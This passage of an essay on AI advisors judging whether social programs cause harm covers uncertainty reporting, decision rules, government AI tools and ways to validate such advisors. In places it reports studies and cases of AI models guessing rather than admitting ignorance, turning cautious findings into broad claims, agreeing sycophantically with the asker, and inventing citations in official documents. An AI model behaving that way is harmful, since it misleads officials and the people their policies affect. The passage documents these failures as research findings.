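| Where? | Five large US cities, among families in public housing in very poor areas |
| Over what period? | Moves from 1994 to 1998, with young children's earnings measured in their mid-twenties |
| Who has no data? | Families outside large cities, families who did not apply, and anyone moving in today's housing market |

The last row is the easiest to leave out, because a language model can produce a fluent estimate even for a group nobody has studied. If the advisor gives such an estimate, it should say that the result comes from studies of other people, and widen the range. A summary can also easily turn "no data on disabled children" into "no effect on disabled children", which means something different.

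Some statisticians would object that asking for results by group invites false alarms. The objection is serious, especially for AI, which can propose 50 subgroups in a few seconds. A false alarm can also do harm if it leads an official to withhold a useful program from people who would have gained. The usual safeguard is to require stronger evidence when testing more groups. With 20 groups, dividing the significance threshold by 20 brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%. But in the tutoring example, where the program harms 30% of children, this also cuts the chance of detecting that harm from 28% to 5%.

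The objection applies mainly to advisors that sort groups into "harmed" and "not harmed". An advisor can instead name a few groups before seeing the results, shrink their estimates and give each a probability of harm. It should mark any group it notices only afterwards as one to test in the next trial. The advisor would then recommend measuring the subgroup whose chance of harm rose from 24% to 47%, but not excluding it yet.

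## How advice should state uncertainty, and what follows for the decision

Suppose a charity in another city has run one randomized trial of a reading program. Scores rose by 0.16 SD, with a standard error of 0.08, which is barely statistically significant. An official asks an AI policy advisor whether to adopt the program. The advisor could give several kinds of answer based on the trial, and the official would learn much more about the risk of harm from some than from others.

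### From a verdict to a range of probabilities

The simplest answer is a verdict, such as "The program works, so the city should adopt it." The official can act on it immediately but can't tell whether the advisor is 55% or 99% sure. In giving a verdict, the advisor also judges that the likely gain is worth the cost, which is the official's decision to make.

A point estimate at least gives the size of the effect. It should be lower than the trial's result of 0.16 SD, because most programs achieve less than that. Suppose the advisor takes its base rate from the invented set of 1,000 programs described earlier, whose true effects average 0.05 SD with a spread of 0.10 SD. Shrinking the trial's result toward that average gives an estimate of 0.12 SD. An interval also shows how uncertain the estimate is, and the 80% interval here runs from 0.04 to 0.20 SD. There is still a 10% chance that the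 true effect is below this interval, so the program is not certain to be safe, though some readers would conclude that it is because the whole interval is above zero.

The probability of harm is more directly relevant to the official's question. In this example, the chance that the true effect is negative is 3%, and the chance of a loss larger than 0.05 SD is 0.4%. The official still needs the estimate of the effect, because the program with the lowest probability of harm could be one that does no good.

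All these figures assume that the program would have the same effect in the official's city as in the charity's. The next table shows what happens without that assumption. In the middle row, half of the variance in effects comes from differences between programs and half from differences between places.

| How far the trial's result carries over | Best estimate | 80% interval | Chance of harm | Chance of a loss above 0.05 SD |
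|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 0.12 SD | 0.04 to 0.20 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Half | 0.08 SD | −0.03 to 0.20 | 18% | 7% |
| Not at all | 0.05 SD | −0.08 to 0.18 | 31% | 16% |

A trial in one city can't show which row's assumption about carryover is right. The advisor should therefore say that the chance of harm is between 3% and 31%, and explain which assumption leads to each figure. If the official wants a single number, 18% is reasonable if the advisor states the assumption behind it. The top of the interval is almost the same in every row, so a wrong assumption about carryover mainly distorts the estimate of harm.

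### Incredible certitude

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticized analysts who base confident predictions about policies on unsupported assumptions. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists six practices that contribute to this false certainty. The examples below come from programs discussed in this and earlier sections.

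| Practice | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction that may not be true | "A steady adult friend keeps boys out of crime" |
| Dueling certitudes | Different assumptions lead to contradictory predictions | Simulations in which the Swedish payment raised vaccination by 45 points or lowered it by 5 |
| Conflating science and advocacy | Analysts choose assumptions that produce the conclusion they want | Blaming every bad result on poor delivery |
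| Wishful extrapolation | Analysts apply a result elsewhere without good grounds | Expecting a gain of 0.16 SD in every city |
| Illogical certitude | A logical error leads to an unfounded conclusion | Treating a null result as proof of no effect |
| Media overreach | Public reports are premature or exaggerated | Acclaim for the Camden program before its trial |

Manski instead proposes starting with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, then adding stronger ones and showing how the answer changes. Suppose a job program's follow-up survey reaches 80% of participants and 90% of the control group. Among those reached, 60% of participants and 55% of the control group have work. Analysts often assume that the people who didn't answer are like those who did, which gives an effect of 5 percentage points.

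Without any assumption about the missing people, employment could be anywhere from 48% to 68% among participants and from 49.5% to 59.5% in the control group. The effect could therefore be anywhere from −11.5 to +18.5 points. A compromise is to assume that, in each group, the missing people's employment rate is within 10 points of the rate among those who answered. The effect is then between 2 and 8 points. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

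A survey ten times as large with the same response rates would leave these ranges unchanged. To narrow them, the city needs a different kind of data, such as tax records, or a believable assumption. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, see no sign that AI systems of the current type will handle missing data better than people do. They are right that no amount of computing can recover an answer that the data don't contain. But a model may still supply relevant evidence from elsewhere, and the models Vivalt tested predicted trial results better than simple rules did.

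Manski argues that researchers are tempted to overstate their certainty because other scientists reward strong findings and the public rewards simple recommendations. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) concludes that overstating certainty has some appeal only in certain limited contexts. One objection to reporting a range such as −11.5 to +18.5 is that it is too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski also recognize the opposite mistake of ignoring credible information, which they call nihilism. An AI policy advisor that answers every question with "the evidence is mixed" makes this mistake.

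### How current models express doubt

Many leading models guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know, which it calls the hallucination rate. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

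Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon would answer about 58 correctly, get about 5 wrong and decline about 37. If it guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, it would get about 25 wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often even though it answered a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so knowing more doesn't make a model more likely to decline questions it can't answer. These rates can't be compared with older ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October.

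The test covers known facts, but nobody yet knows the effect of an untried program. GPT-6 Astra guessed on half of the questions it couldn't answer, yet its 80% intervals in Vivalt's study contained about 80% of the trial results. Officials should therefore ask a model for an interval or a probability, because it may not state its uncertainty unprompted.

Models can also remove doubts that a study's authors expressed. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers ("parental warmth is protective"), changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts.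 The number rose to 80 when the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies. In summaries of full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for models as for expert writers.

The standard was strict, because a summary counted as broad if it merely changed "improved" to "improves". The models tested are also old now, and the summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Still, a summary that changes "scores improved in 12 schools" to "the program improves scores" encourages an official to assume that the result will hold elsewhere.

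One possible reason is that models give broad claims more weight than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions higher than laypeople or experts did. Models may also rely on abstracts when the full text isn't available. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, one model interpreted the main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The difference appeared mostly outside the social sciences, so it is weak evidence about social programs.

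A model can also reach a clear judgment but fail to state it plainly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted papers on language models, and reviewers had judged them to be new. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of these questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The systems usually acknowledged that the question was open but said earlier work had mostly answered it, often exaggerating what that work had covered. Of 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, 34 were wrong, and the systems rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately.

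A similar error could easily mislead an official who asks whether anyone has tested a program on rural teenagers. The model might reply that researchers have "largely" studied the matter and cite trials in big cities. More capable models may not solve this. Across 22 models, Zyskind found that the more capable ones made better judgments, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgments.

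GPT-6 Astra's share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95% when its yes-or-no judgment was obtained separately and put into a fixed template, which gave the judgment first and then explained what the closest paper had left unanswered. Telling the models to begin with their judgment helped much less, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly settled. A developer could adapt the template method to policy advice by asking the model for the probability of harm in a separate step and printing it at the top of the answer.

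Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person asking, is another reason to be careful with wording. The closest evidence for social policy is the large drop in accuracy under He's false-consensus prompt, but that prompt attributed the view to analysts, so it doesn't show how a model responds to an official's own opinion. An official can check for sycophancy by asking "How likely is the program to raise scores?" in one session and "How likely is the program to lower scores?" in another. Answers of 85% and 40% can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%, and the model may be agreeing with the outcome each question mentions.

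### Rewriting an overconfident recommendation

For the reading program, an overconfident advisor might write: "Research shows that this program significantly improves reading. The city should introduce it in all schools." A more useful version would be:

> I would test the program in some of your schools before deciding on the rest. It has about an 18% chance of lowering reading scores after a year, and a 7% chance of lowering them by more than 0.05 SD. The best estimate is a gain of 0.08 SD, with an 80% chance that the true effect is between −0.03 and 0.20. Large trials of education programs have found an average gain of 0.06 SD, and 3% of them found significant harm. The only trial of this program, run by a charity in another city, found a gain of 0.16 SD. That result was barely significant, and I assume that it only partly carries over to your schools. The chance of harm would be 3% if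 it carried over fully and 31% if it didn't carry over at all. The trial did not report results for children with disabilities. If an equally precise trial in your schools also found a gain of 0.16 SD, the chance of harm would fall to about 2%. If it found a loss of 0.10 SD, the chance would rise to about 64% and I would advise against the program. Another trial elsewhere with a gain of 0.16 SD would reduce the chance of harm only to about 12%.

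This version is much longer than the original, and a busy official may stop after the first paragraph, so the recommendation and the probability of harm come first. The last paragraph is useful because it commits the advisor in advance to how it will interpret new evidence. It also shows that this city would learn much more from a local trial than from another trial elsewhere, which the official could not tell from the overconfident version.

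### What a forecast leaves undecided

An official can't decide whether to adopt a program from the probability of harm alone, even if that probability is accurate. Suppose a different program has a 70% chance of producing a net benefit of $4 million and a 30% chance of causing a net loss of $8 million. Its average net benefit is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 8, or $0.4 million, compared with zero for doing nothing. The program is only narrowly worth adopting on these figures, because the average becomes negative if the chance of harm is above one in three.

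If the city could learn the true effect first, it would adopt the program only if the program helped. That choice would be worth 0.7 × 4, or $2.8 million on average. Perfect information is therefore worth up to 2.8 − 0.4, or $2.4 million.

Pilots give imperfect information but can still be worthwhile. Suppose a pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the program helps or harms, and the city adopts the program only after a good result. The average outcome is 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 8, or $1.76 million, which is $1.36 million better than adopting the program immediately. If delay reduces the program's value by a fifth, the advantage falls to about $1 million, and the pilot is still worth running if it costs less than that. But if the pilot is right only 55% of the time, it is worth $0.06 million before subtracting any loss from delay. A pilot as noisy as the one in the Ghanaian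 vaccination trial might not be worth its cost.

More evidence is worth less when the decision is already clear. If the chance of harm were 5%, adopting the program would be worth $3.4 million on average, and even perfect information would add only $0.4 million. An advisor that always recommends a pilot would waste time and money in such cases.

Advisors should therefore tell officials what probability of harm would change the decision, which in this example is one in three. If the reading program had the same stakes, adopting it would be better than doing nothing anywhere in its range of 3% to 31%, so the official could choose between those two options without knowing the exact figure. A pilot could still be better than either, especially if the true figure is near 31%.

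### When nobody can give a probability

Sometimes the evidence can't support even a rough probability. Suppose experts agree only that treating everyone with a new program would change welfare by somewhere between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 10. One cautious rule, called maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The worst case is a loss of 6 points with the program and no change without it, so anyone following maximin would reject the program, however large the possible gain.

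Minimax regret instead compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight. Regret is the welfare lost by not making that choice. If the city treats nobody and the program would have helped, the regret is 10. If it treats everyone and the program does harm, the regret is 6. Treating only some people reduces the larger of these two regrets:

| Share of people treated | Regret if the program helps | Regret if it harms | Largest regret |
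|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The city minimizes its largest possible regret by making the two regrets equal. If it treats a share *d* of people, the regrets are 10 × (1 − *d*) and 6 × *d*, which are equal when *d* = 10/16, or 62.5%. Each regret is then 3.75. The formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the same value directly, as 10 × 6 / 16.

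*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws or norms of equal treatment may require a city to adopt one policy for everyone. Minimax regret would then favor treating everyone, with a largest regret of 6. If the city treats only some people, choosing them by lottery can partly meet the objection to unequal treatment, because everyone has the same chance. A lottery also provides a control group, so the city can learn whether to expand the program or end it.

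Another reason to treat only some people is that a program may help some and harm others. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) considers an official who wants to avoid concentrating regret on one group but can't direct the program to the people it helps. In the earlier tutoring example, 70% of children gain 0.15 SD and 30% lose 0.20 SD. If the official squares each child's regret before averaging, so that large regrets count more, the best policy is to tutor 57% of the children, even though tutoring helps on average.

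A serious weakness of minimax regret is that its answer depends heavily on the most extreme outcomes anyone considers possible. If the worst loss is 30 points instead of 6, the share of people to treat falls from 62.5% to 25%. An advisor could therefore push the recommended share for almost any program toward zero by assuming worse and worse outcomes. The rule also does not use probabilities, even when they are available. If good evidence puts the chance of a 6-point loss at 3%, and the program would otherwise produce the full 10-point gain, treating only 62.5% of people yields about 3.6 points less on average than treating everyone.

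### Whether harm should count for more than benefit

So far, a dollar of harm has counted the same as a dollar of benefit. One argument for giving harm more weight is that participants may not have consented. Some of the boys in the Cambridge-Somerville study were only five, and a court assigned the young offenders to volunteers or group counseling. People injured by a program they had no choice about joining have a stronger complaint than people who were never offered it. Another argument is that some harm is irreversible. A city that rejects a program this year can introduce it next year, but it can't undo a death or give a teenager back the years spent in prison.

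But people who would have gained from a rejected program usually had no say either, and their loss can be just as permanent. In Moving to Opportunity, the large gains in earnings went to children who moved before they turned 13. If a city spends three years considering such a program, an 11-year-old who could have gained from it will be too old. These losses are hard to see because nobody can tell how much more a particular adult would have earned.

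The usual statistical rules favor doing nothing. Researchers often limit the chance of approving a useless treatment to 5% but accept a 10–20% chance of missing a good one. Manski objects that statistical theory doesn't justify this difference, and that the rules don't account for how much harm each mistake would do.

The education trials described earlier had a standard error of about 0.08 SD, which makes the imbalance much worse. A city that adopts only programs whose trials show a significant benefit will reject a program with a true effect of +0.10 SD about 76% of the time, but will adopt one with a true effect of −0.10 SD less than 0.1% of the time. If it instead adopts every program with a positive estimate, it will make the wrong choice about 11% of the time with either program. An official who also adds a special penalty for harm should account for the caution already built into the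 significance rule.

The best way to add caution is to do it openly. If the city in the $4 million example counts harm double, the average value of adopting the program falls from +$0.4 million to −$2 million, so the city should not adopt it immediately. With harm still counted double, the pilot that is right 80% of the time is worth $1.28 million before subtracting its cost and any loss from delay. The disagreement about how to weigh harm therefore matters much less if the city can run a good pilot.

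Giving extra weight to harm is easiest to justify when people can't refuse a program and the damage could be permanent, and much harder to justify for voluntary tutoring that a child can stop at any time. The weight should not change the forecast. Manski proposes that society decide what counts as welfare and researchers work out what could happen. If an advisor raises the probability of harm from 20% to 35% because the harm would be serious, an official who also gives harm extra weight will count the same concern twice.

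## AI in government policy work, and how officials use advice

An estimate of the probability of harm is useful only if officials ask for it and consider it. As of late 2026, governments mostly use AI to read, sort and summarize text. A few teams use it to look for policy options, but in the best-documented cases people still judge what a program would do and decide whether to adopt it.

### Sorting and summarizing

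The most thoroughly tested use of AI in policy work is sorting replies to public consultations, in which a government asks people what they think of a proposal. A British government team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to do this. A model suggests themes for each question, the policy team edits and approves them, and the model then matches each reply to one or more themes.

Consult's first live test was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 replies. The government's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives Consult an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1, which combines the share of its matches between replies and themes that are correct with the share of correct matches it finds. If both shares were 76%, about 24 of every 100 matches Consult made would be wrong, and it would miss about 24 of every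 100 correct ones. According to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, Consult's errors had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes.

That may be accurate enough to find the most common complaints, but not rare warnings. Suppose 10 of 2,000 replies explain how a program could hurt some children. The tool could miss all ten without changing the ranking. Bonell and colleagues recommend asking local people for this kind of information. The Department for Transport has a similar tool, and its developers warned that a model may do worse on replies in poor English or slang, according to Computer Weekly. The people who write such replies may be the ones a social program affects most.

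Initial tests suggested that Consult would make the analysis 400 times cheaper. The government spends about £20 million a year on some 500 consultations, or about £40,000 each, so the cost of each would fall to about £100. However, in the Incubator for AI's evaluation of a consultation with 800 replies, staff found the main themes faster but still had to read every reply to write the full report.

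Government announcements have sometimes claimed more for AI than the evidence supported. In PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025), a minister promises to use the tool, Consult, "very soon", while the department responsible says it needs more evaluation before a wider rollout. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that the government later credited AI with speeding up its decision to replace the water regulator. Consult had sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the industry in two hours, a very different task from recommending a new regulator.

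Officials also use AI to summarize evidence and draft briefs. An interview in Think Digital Partners' *Making AI work for government* (2026) describes these as "quiet productivity uses", and many of them as business as usual done slightly faster. It cites research with Microsoft in which about 65% of public sector respondents were experimenting with AI. That figure shows interest, but it might include people who tried a chatbot only once.

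### Suggesting what to do

Some tools come closer to giving policy advice. In early 2025, the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* described language models as increasingly useful for suggesting interventions to achieve a goal. In one demonstration, Redbox, a British government tool, summarized a regulator's ideas for fixing problems with the electricity grid. The Singapore government's Ideathon tool generates ideas and lets officials adjust how creative the ideas are.

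The most detailed account concerns Policy Atlas, a tool from the British charity Nesta that finds and summarizes policy evidence from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which 40 people in the health department and 10 in the Cabinet Office used the tool on live policy questions. They most often valued it for quick overviews and for comparing what other countries had tried. One user said it saved a lot of time in finding evidence, but none in understanding and weighing it. The account was written by the tool's makers, and its usage data and interviews can't show whether anyone made a better decision.

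A longer list of options can also make the best one look better than it is. Suppose 20 programs all have a true effect of 0.05 SD, and each has had one trial with a standard error of 0.08. The best-looking result will average about 0.20 SD, four times the true effect. With only three programs, it would average 0.12 SD. A tool that searches worldwide for promising programs therefore needs to shrink the published results more carefully than an official who knows of only three.

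Edwards and colleagues tested whether models could write recommendations like those in official reviews, using 493 recommendations from 110 reports on British care homes, American foster care and serious incidents involving children in Britain. The models saw the evidence behind each recommendation and wrote their own. Subject experts rated a sample of GPT-4o's versions from 1 to 3. The recommendations it wrote without being shown an example averaged at least 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and about 2.5 for agreement with the official version. The experts judged about 60% of them practical enough to implement.

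Edwards and colleagues do not give a comparable figure for the official recommendations, so 60% could be better or worse than what people write. Some of the reports may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Matching an official recommendation is also weak evidence of good advice, because the official recommendation may itself be poor. One was to produce a "7 minute briefing" on how staff should act on gut feelings.

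AI may also have played a part in ending programs. In an opinion article, *Can AI help us to humanize government?*, Howard (2026) describes AI being used and misused in a "scattershot" effort to cut American programs through the Department of Government Efficiency in early 2025. This is one commentator's judgment, and it does not show that anyone asked a model what would happen to the people who lost a program.

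### Rules and records

Governments disagree about how much officials should use AI. According to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026), Irish civil servants can use certain AI tools, but not to write answers for members of parliament or the media. British guidance had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI until the AI minister ordered changes to it. *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026) reported the change in October.

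Record-keeping is also uneven. DSIT's *Consult*, a public entry in a government register, describes the Consult tool and names the post responsible for it. But the Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what it produces, according to a freedom of information request reported in Thomas (2026), *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. A register of tools doesn't record how often officials paste a proposal into a chatbot and ask whether it would work, so the extent of AI policy advice is unknown and could be well above what governments have documented.

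### Two views from people who know government

Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, argues for new tools partly because governments sometimes decide badly without them. Gilbert, who used to work in the data science team at 10 Downing Street, describes seeing four men from the same school write a policy there overnight. She argues that in nearly every failure, nobody asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws.

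Her main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice began handing low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paying them by results, without a pilot. Reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Instead, the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offenses per reoffender rose by 22%.

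An advisor could have correctly predicted the direction of the first result and still missed the harm. If the share who reoffend falls from 50% to 48% while each reoffender commits 22% more offenses, total offenses rise by about 17%. These are before-and-after changes, so they don't show how much of the increase the reform caused. The flaw in the payment scheme is easier to establish, and a model could have found it by reading the plan and checking when the data would arrive.

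But the ministry went ahead over the objections of probation staff, so an AI that repeated those objections might have changed nothing. According to Pignataro's *Predicting the Future?* (2026), policy experts similarly dismissed Gilbert's data models, which led her to conclude that the experts often relied on personal confidence instead of accuracy.

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge are more concerned with who controls the analysis. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Leam (2026) describes how they compared four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI. In the table, a code is a label for a meaningful passage, and a theme is a group of related codes.

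| Method | What it produced | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Close reading by five experts | The standard for depth | Everything |
| Statistical model that finds words used together | 14 rough topics without quotations | Very little |
| GPT-4 in a chat window, following a written protocol | 713 codes, grouped into 12 themes | Check the output throughout and develop the themes |
| Script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, reduced to 9 | Write the instructions and the rules for merging themes |

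All four methods found the same core subjects, but only the experts caught unstated assumptions in the documents. Turobov and Coyle recommend the chat method as the default because every code comes with a quotation that an analyst can check, and people still do the interpreting. The test used the experts' reading as the standard for depth, so it is poorly suited to showing what they missed. The GPT-4 model also dates from 2024, and a newer one might overlook less context.

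Turobov and Coyle argue that, whichever model is used, the person who writes the script's rules for reducing 57 themes to nine decides what those nine are. If "could make some pupils worse" becomes part of "implementation challenges", a minister will probably never hear about it. Turobov and Coyle therefore want a named official in each department to approve the method and answer for its results.

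### Invented evidence in official documents

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told organizations applying for teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how healthy bodies function. Its notices cited seven studies in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the groups challenging the rules looked up the studies and found that two did not exist. Three had real authors but had never appeared in the journals cited, and similar articles by those authors did not support the claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, although HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions.

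In August a federal judge called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The judge blocked the changes, according to Vohnoutka (2026), *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, and Langreo (2026), *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*. The judge inferred the use of AI from the kind of error, which is reasonable but not proof, and the errors don't show whether AI had any part in choosing the policy.

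The missing evidence mattered because Congress reserves 75% of the program's money for approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". HHS acknowledged that there were almost no body literacy standards in the country, so there was little to evaluate. Programs in this field need trials because even well-meant ones may do harm, and at least one youth program appeared to raise the pregnancy rate it was meant to cut.

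*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes the same problem in a consultants' report for a Canadian province on its shortage of nurses and doctors, which cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases, as of June 2026, of AI-generated text or citations in official or semi-official documents. Nobody knows how many documents written with AI had accurate references, so these cases can't show how common the problem is.

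Looking up the seven HHS references would have exposed all five bad ones. But an official who only corrected the journal names would have ended up with three real articles that still didn't support the policy. Someone also has to read each source and compare it with the claim. In the HHS case, an opposing lawyer did this after publication, but a program with no organized opponents may never get such scrutiny.

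The invented citations do not show how well a model forecasts. A model can make up a reference and still predict a trial's result fairly well, and the models in Vivalt's study did not have to cite anything. Accurate references would not make a forecast reliable either, because the journals are biased toward successful results.

### How officials respond to evidence

Some officials act on research when they get it. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs after learning them. In the other, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

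Reminder letters are cheap, simple and useful to a mayor, so the result may not apply to evidence against a popular program. The officials also gave more weight to larger studies, which is sensible, but on average they weighted studies from rich and poor countries equally. Ignoring that difference is riskier, because the chance of harm from the reading program depended heavily on how far the charity's result applied in the official's city.

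In experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers, Vivalt and Aidan Coville also found that participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Both habits can lead officials to overlook harm. The charity's trial found a gain of 0.16 SD with a standard error of 0.08, which left a 3% chance of harm if the result carried over fully. If a trial of another program found the same gain with a standard error of 0.20, the chance would be about 21%. An official who looked only at the gains would consider the two programs equally safe.

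Suppose the more precise trial had instead found a loss of 0.10 SD. The best estimate of the true effect would then be a loss of 0.04 SD. An official who gave this bad news half the weight it should have would expect an effect of about zero, and might let the program continue.

Experiments like these could test whether officials respond differently to a forecast from an AI. The government evaluations described above measure only whether a tool sorts text correctly or saves time. Gilbert's experience suggests that officials may dismiss a model that contradicts them, while the invented citations suggest that they may accept output without checking it when it supports a policy. An accurate advisor would do little to protect an official who did both, because the official would give its warnings less weight than its encouragement.

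### From the analyst to the minister

An analyst may take uncertainty seriously but rarely makes the final decision. The analyst writes a paper, a senior official shortens it, and the minister's private office may shorten it again. Redbox began as a tool for this last step, according to Apolitical's *How to cut through the AI hype and build real solutions*, because ministers often have to form a view on 200-page documents. If each of three successive summaries has an 80% chance of keeping a warning about harm, the minister will see the warning about half the time.

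Senior decision-makers also want short accounts. A former Downing Street adviser told Policy Atlas and Kanders that the tool could help with "telling the story at pace". They say these users also need to know the important uncertainties, but a range of estimates is easy to leave out of a short account, and AI models tend to turn cautious findings into general claims when they summarize.

The Institute for Government also warns that a model's first draft may favor some political principles over others without stating them, and that an official who doesn't question the draft could pass those assumptions on to a minister who disagrees with them. For example, a draft might recommend adopting the reading program on the assumption that an 18% chance of harm is acceptable. If the next summary keeps the recommendation but omits the 18% figure, the minister can't know that the recommendation depends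 on accepting that risk.

A minister can avoid this chain by asking a model directly. There are then fewer chances for the warning to get lost, but the answer also bypasses the officials who might notice that the trial took place in another city or left out disabled children. The Institute for Government worries that ministers could become attached to superficial talking points obtained this way, making it harder for officials to advise them well.

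## How to validate an advisor before relying on it

Ministers, and the analysts who ask on their behalf, need to know how far to trust a model's answer before they ask for it. A government could find out with six tests. Some compare the model's forecasts with trial results, which is fairly cheap, while others follow real decisions, which can take years.

### Six tests

The easiest way to test an advisor is to ask it to forecast the results of trials that came out after its knowledge cutoff. Vivalt's study is a good model, partly because of its safeguards against leaks. Vivalt searched talks, abstracts and news stories for early disclosures, and whoever judged whether a question matched a published result could not see the forecasts. She also tried removing the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, because a leaked result would look like an unusually good forecast. Even after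 she removed up to half of the papers, every model had smaller errors than the better of two simple rules. Evaluators working for a government should repeat the questions with each trial's plan cut down to the length of an ordinary proposal. Any loss of accuracy will show how much the advisor depends on details that officials don't have.

Recent trials contain few harmful results, so another test uses a set of trials that evaluators have chosen to include many harmful and null results. Each harmful program should be paired with a harmless one that has the same aim and a similar description. Otherwise an advisor could pass by distrusting every program that involves a prison. The famous cases are in the training data, so evaluators need recent results, including ones from government reports and dissertations, and should keep the set secret. This test can show whether the advisor distinguishes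 harmful programs from harmless ones, but because evaluators chose the mix, it can't directly show how often the advisor's warnings would be right in ordinary use.

Both tests rely on the developer to report the cutoff accurately. Registering forecasts before a trial's results exist avoids this problem. The evaluator publicly files the forecast with the model version, settings and exact prompt, so nobody can later pick whichever prompt scored best. That matters because accuracy in the food policy study described earlier ranged from 23% to 79% across four prompts. The drawback is that the evaluator has to wait for the trial's results.

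In silent running, the AI and a department's human advisors make separate forecasts on the same questions, but the people making the decisions don't see the AI's answers. The department can then compare the AI with the advice it would replace, using real proposals with all their gaps. But if ministers reject 30 of 100 proposals, nobody will learn what those 30 would have done, so nobody can grade the AI's warnings about them. Grading the forecasts for the other 70 requires control groups. A department can create some of these by allocating places by lottery whenever a program has too many applicants.

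A randomized pilot tests the recommended program but reveals little about the advisor. If the advisor gave an 18% chance of harm and the pilot finds harm, the forecast may still have been reasonable. The pilot's main purpose is to limit the damage, so its staff should decide in advance when to stop. If they check the data five times and stop whenever the loss is statistically significant by the usual standard, a program with no effect has about a 7% chance of being stopped for harm, instead of 2.5% with a single check.

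One alternative is to stop a pilot when the chance of a loss larger than 0.05 SD passes 50%. The reading program from the earlier section on uncertainty had an 18% chance of lowering scores. If its pilot shows a loss of 0.10 SD halfway through, the chance of harm rises to 44%, but the chance of a loss above 0.05 SD is only 20%, so the pilot continues. It would stop only if the interim loss reached about 0.25 SD. A city might want a stricter rule where children can't leave the program. A serious injury should stop a pilot without any calculation.

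The remaining test is to give officials the AI's report for some decisions, chosen at random, and just the usual briefing for the rest. Only this test shows whether the advice improves decisions, since officials may ignore good warnings or accept bad ones. But harmful results are so rare that a trial measuring them would need about 1,350 adopted programs in each group to detect a fall from 3.4% to 1.7% in the share that do harm.

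In a quicker version, officials decide on proposals whose trials have finished but whose results are not yet public. If they would approve 60% of the harmful proposals without the advice and 40% with it, about 100 decisions on harmful proposals under each condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. Some of the proposals should be ones the advisor gets wrong, so that the test shows whether officials follow bad advice. The weakness of this version is that nobody's career depends on the decisions.

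### Why harm detection needs its own test

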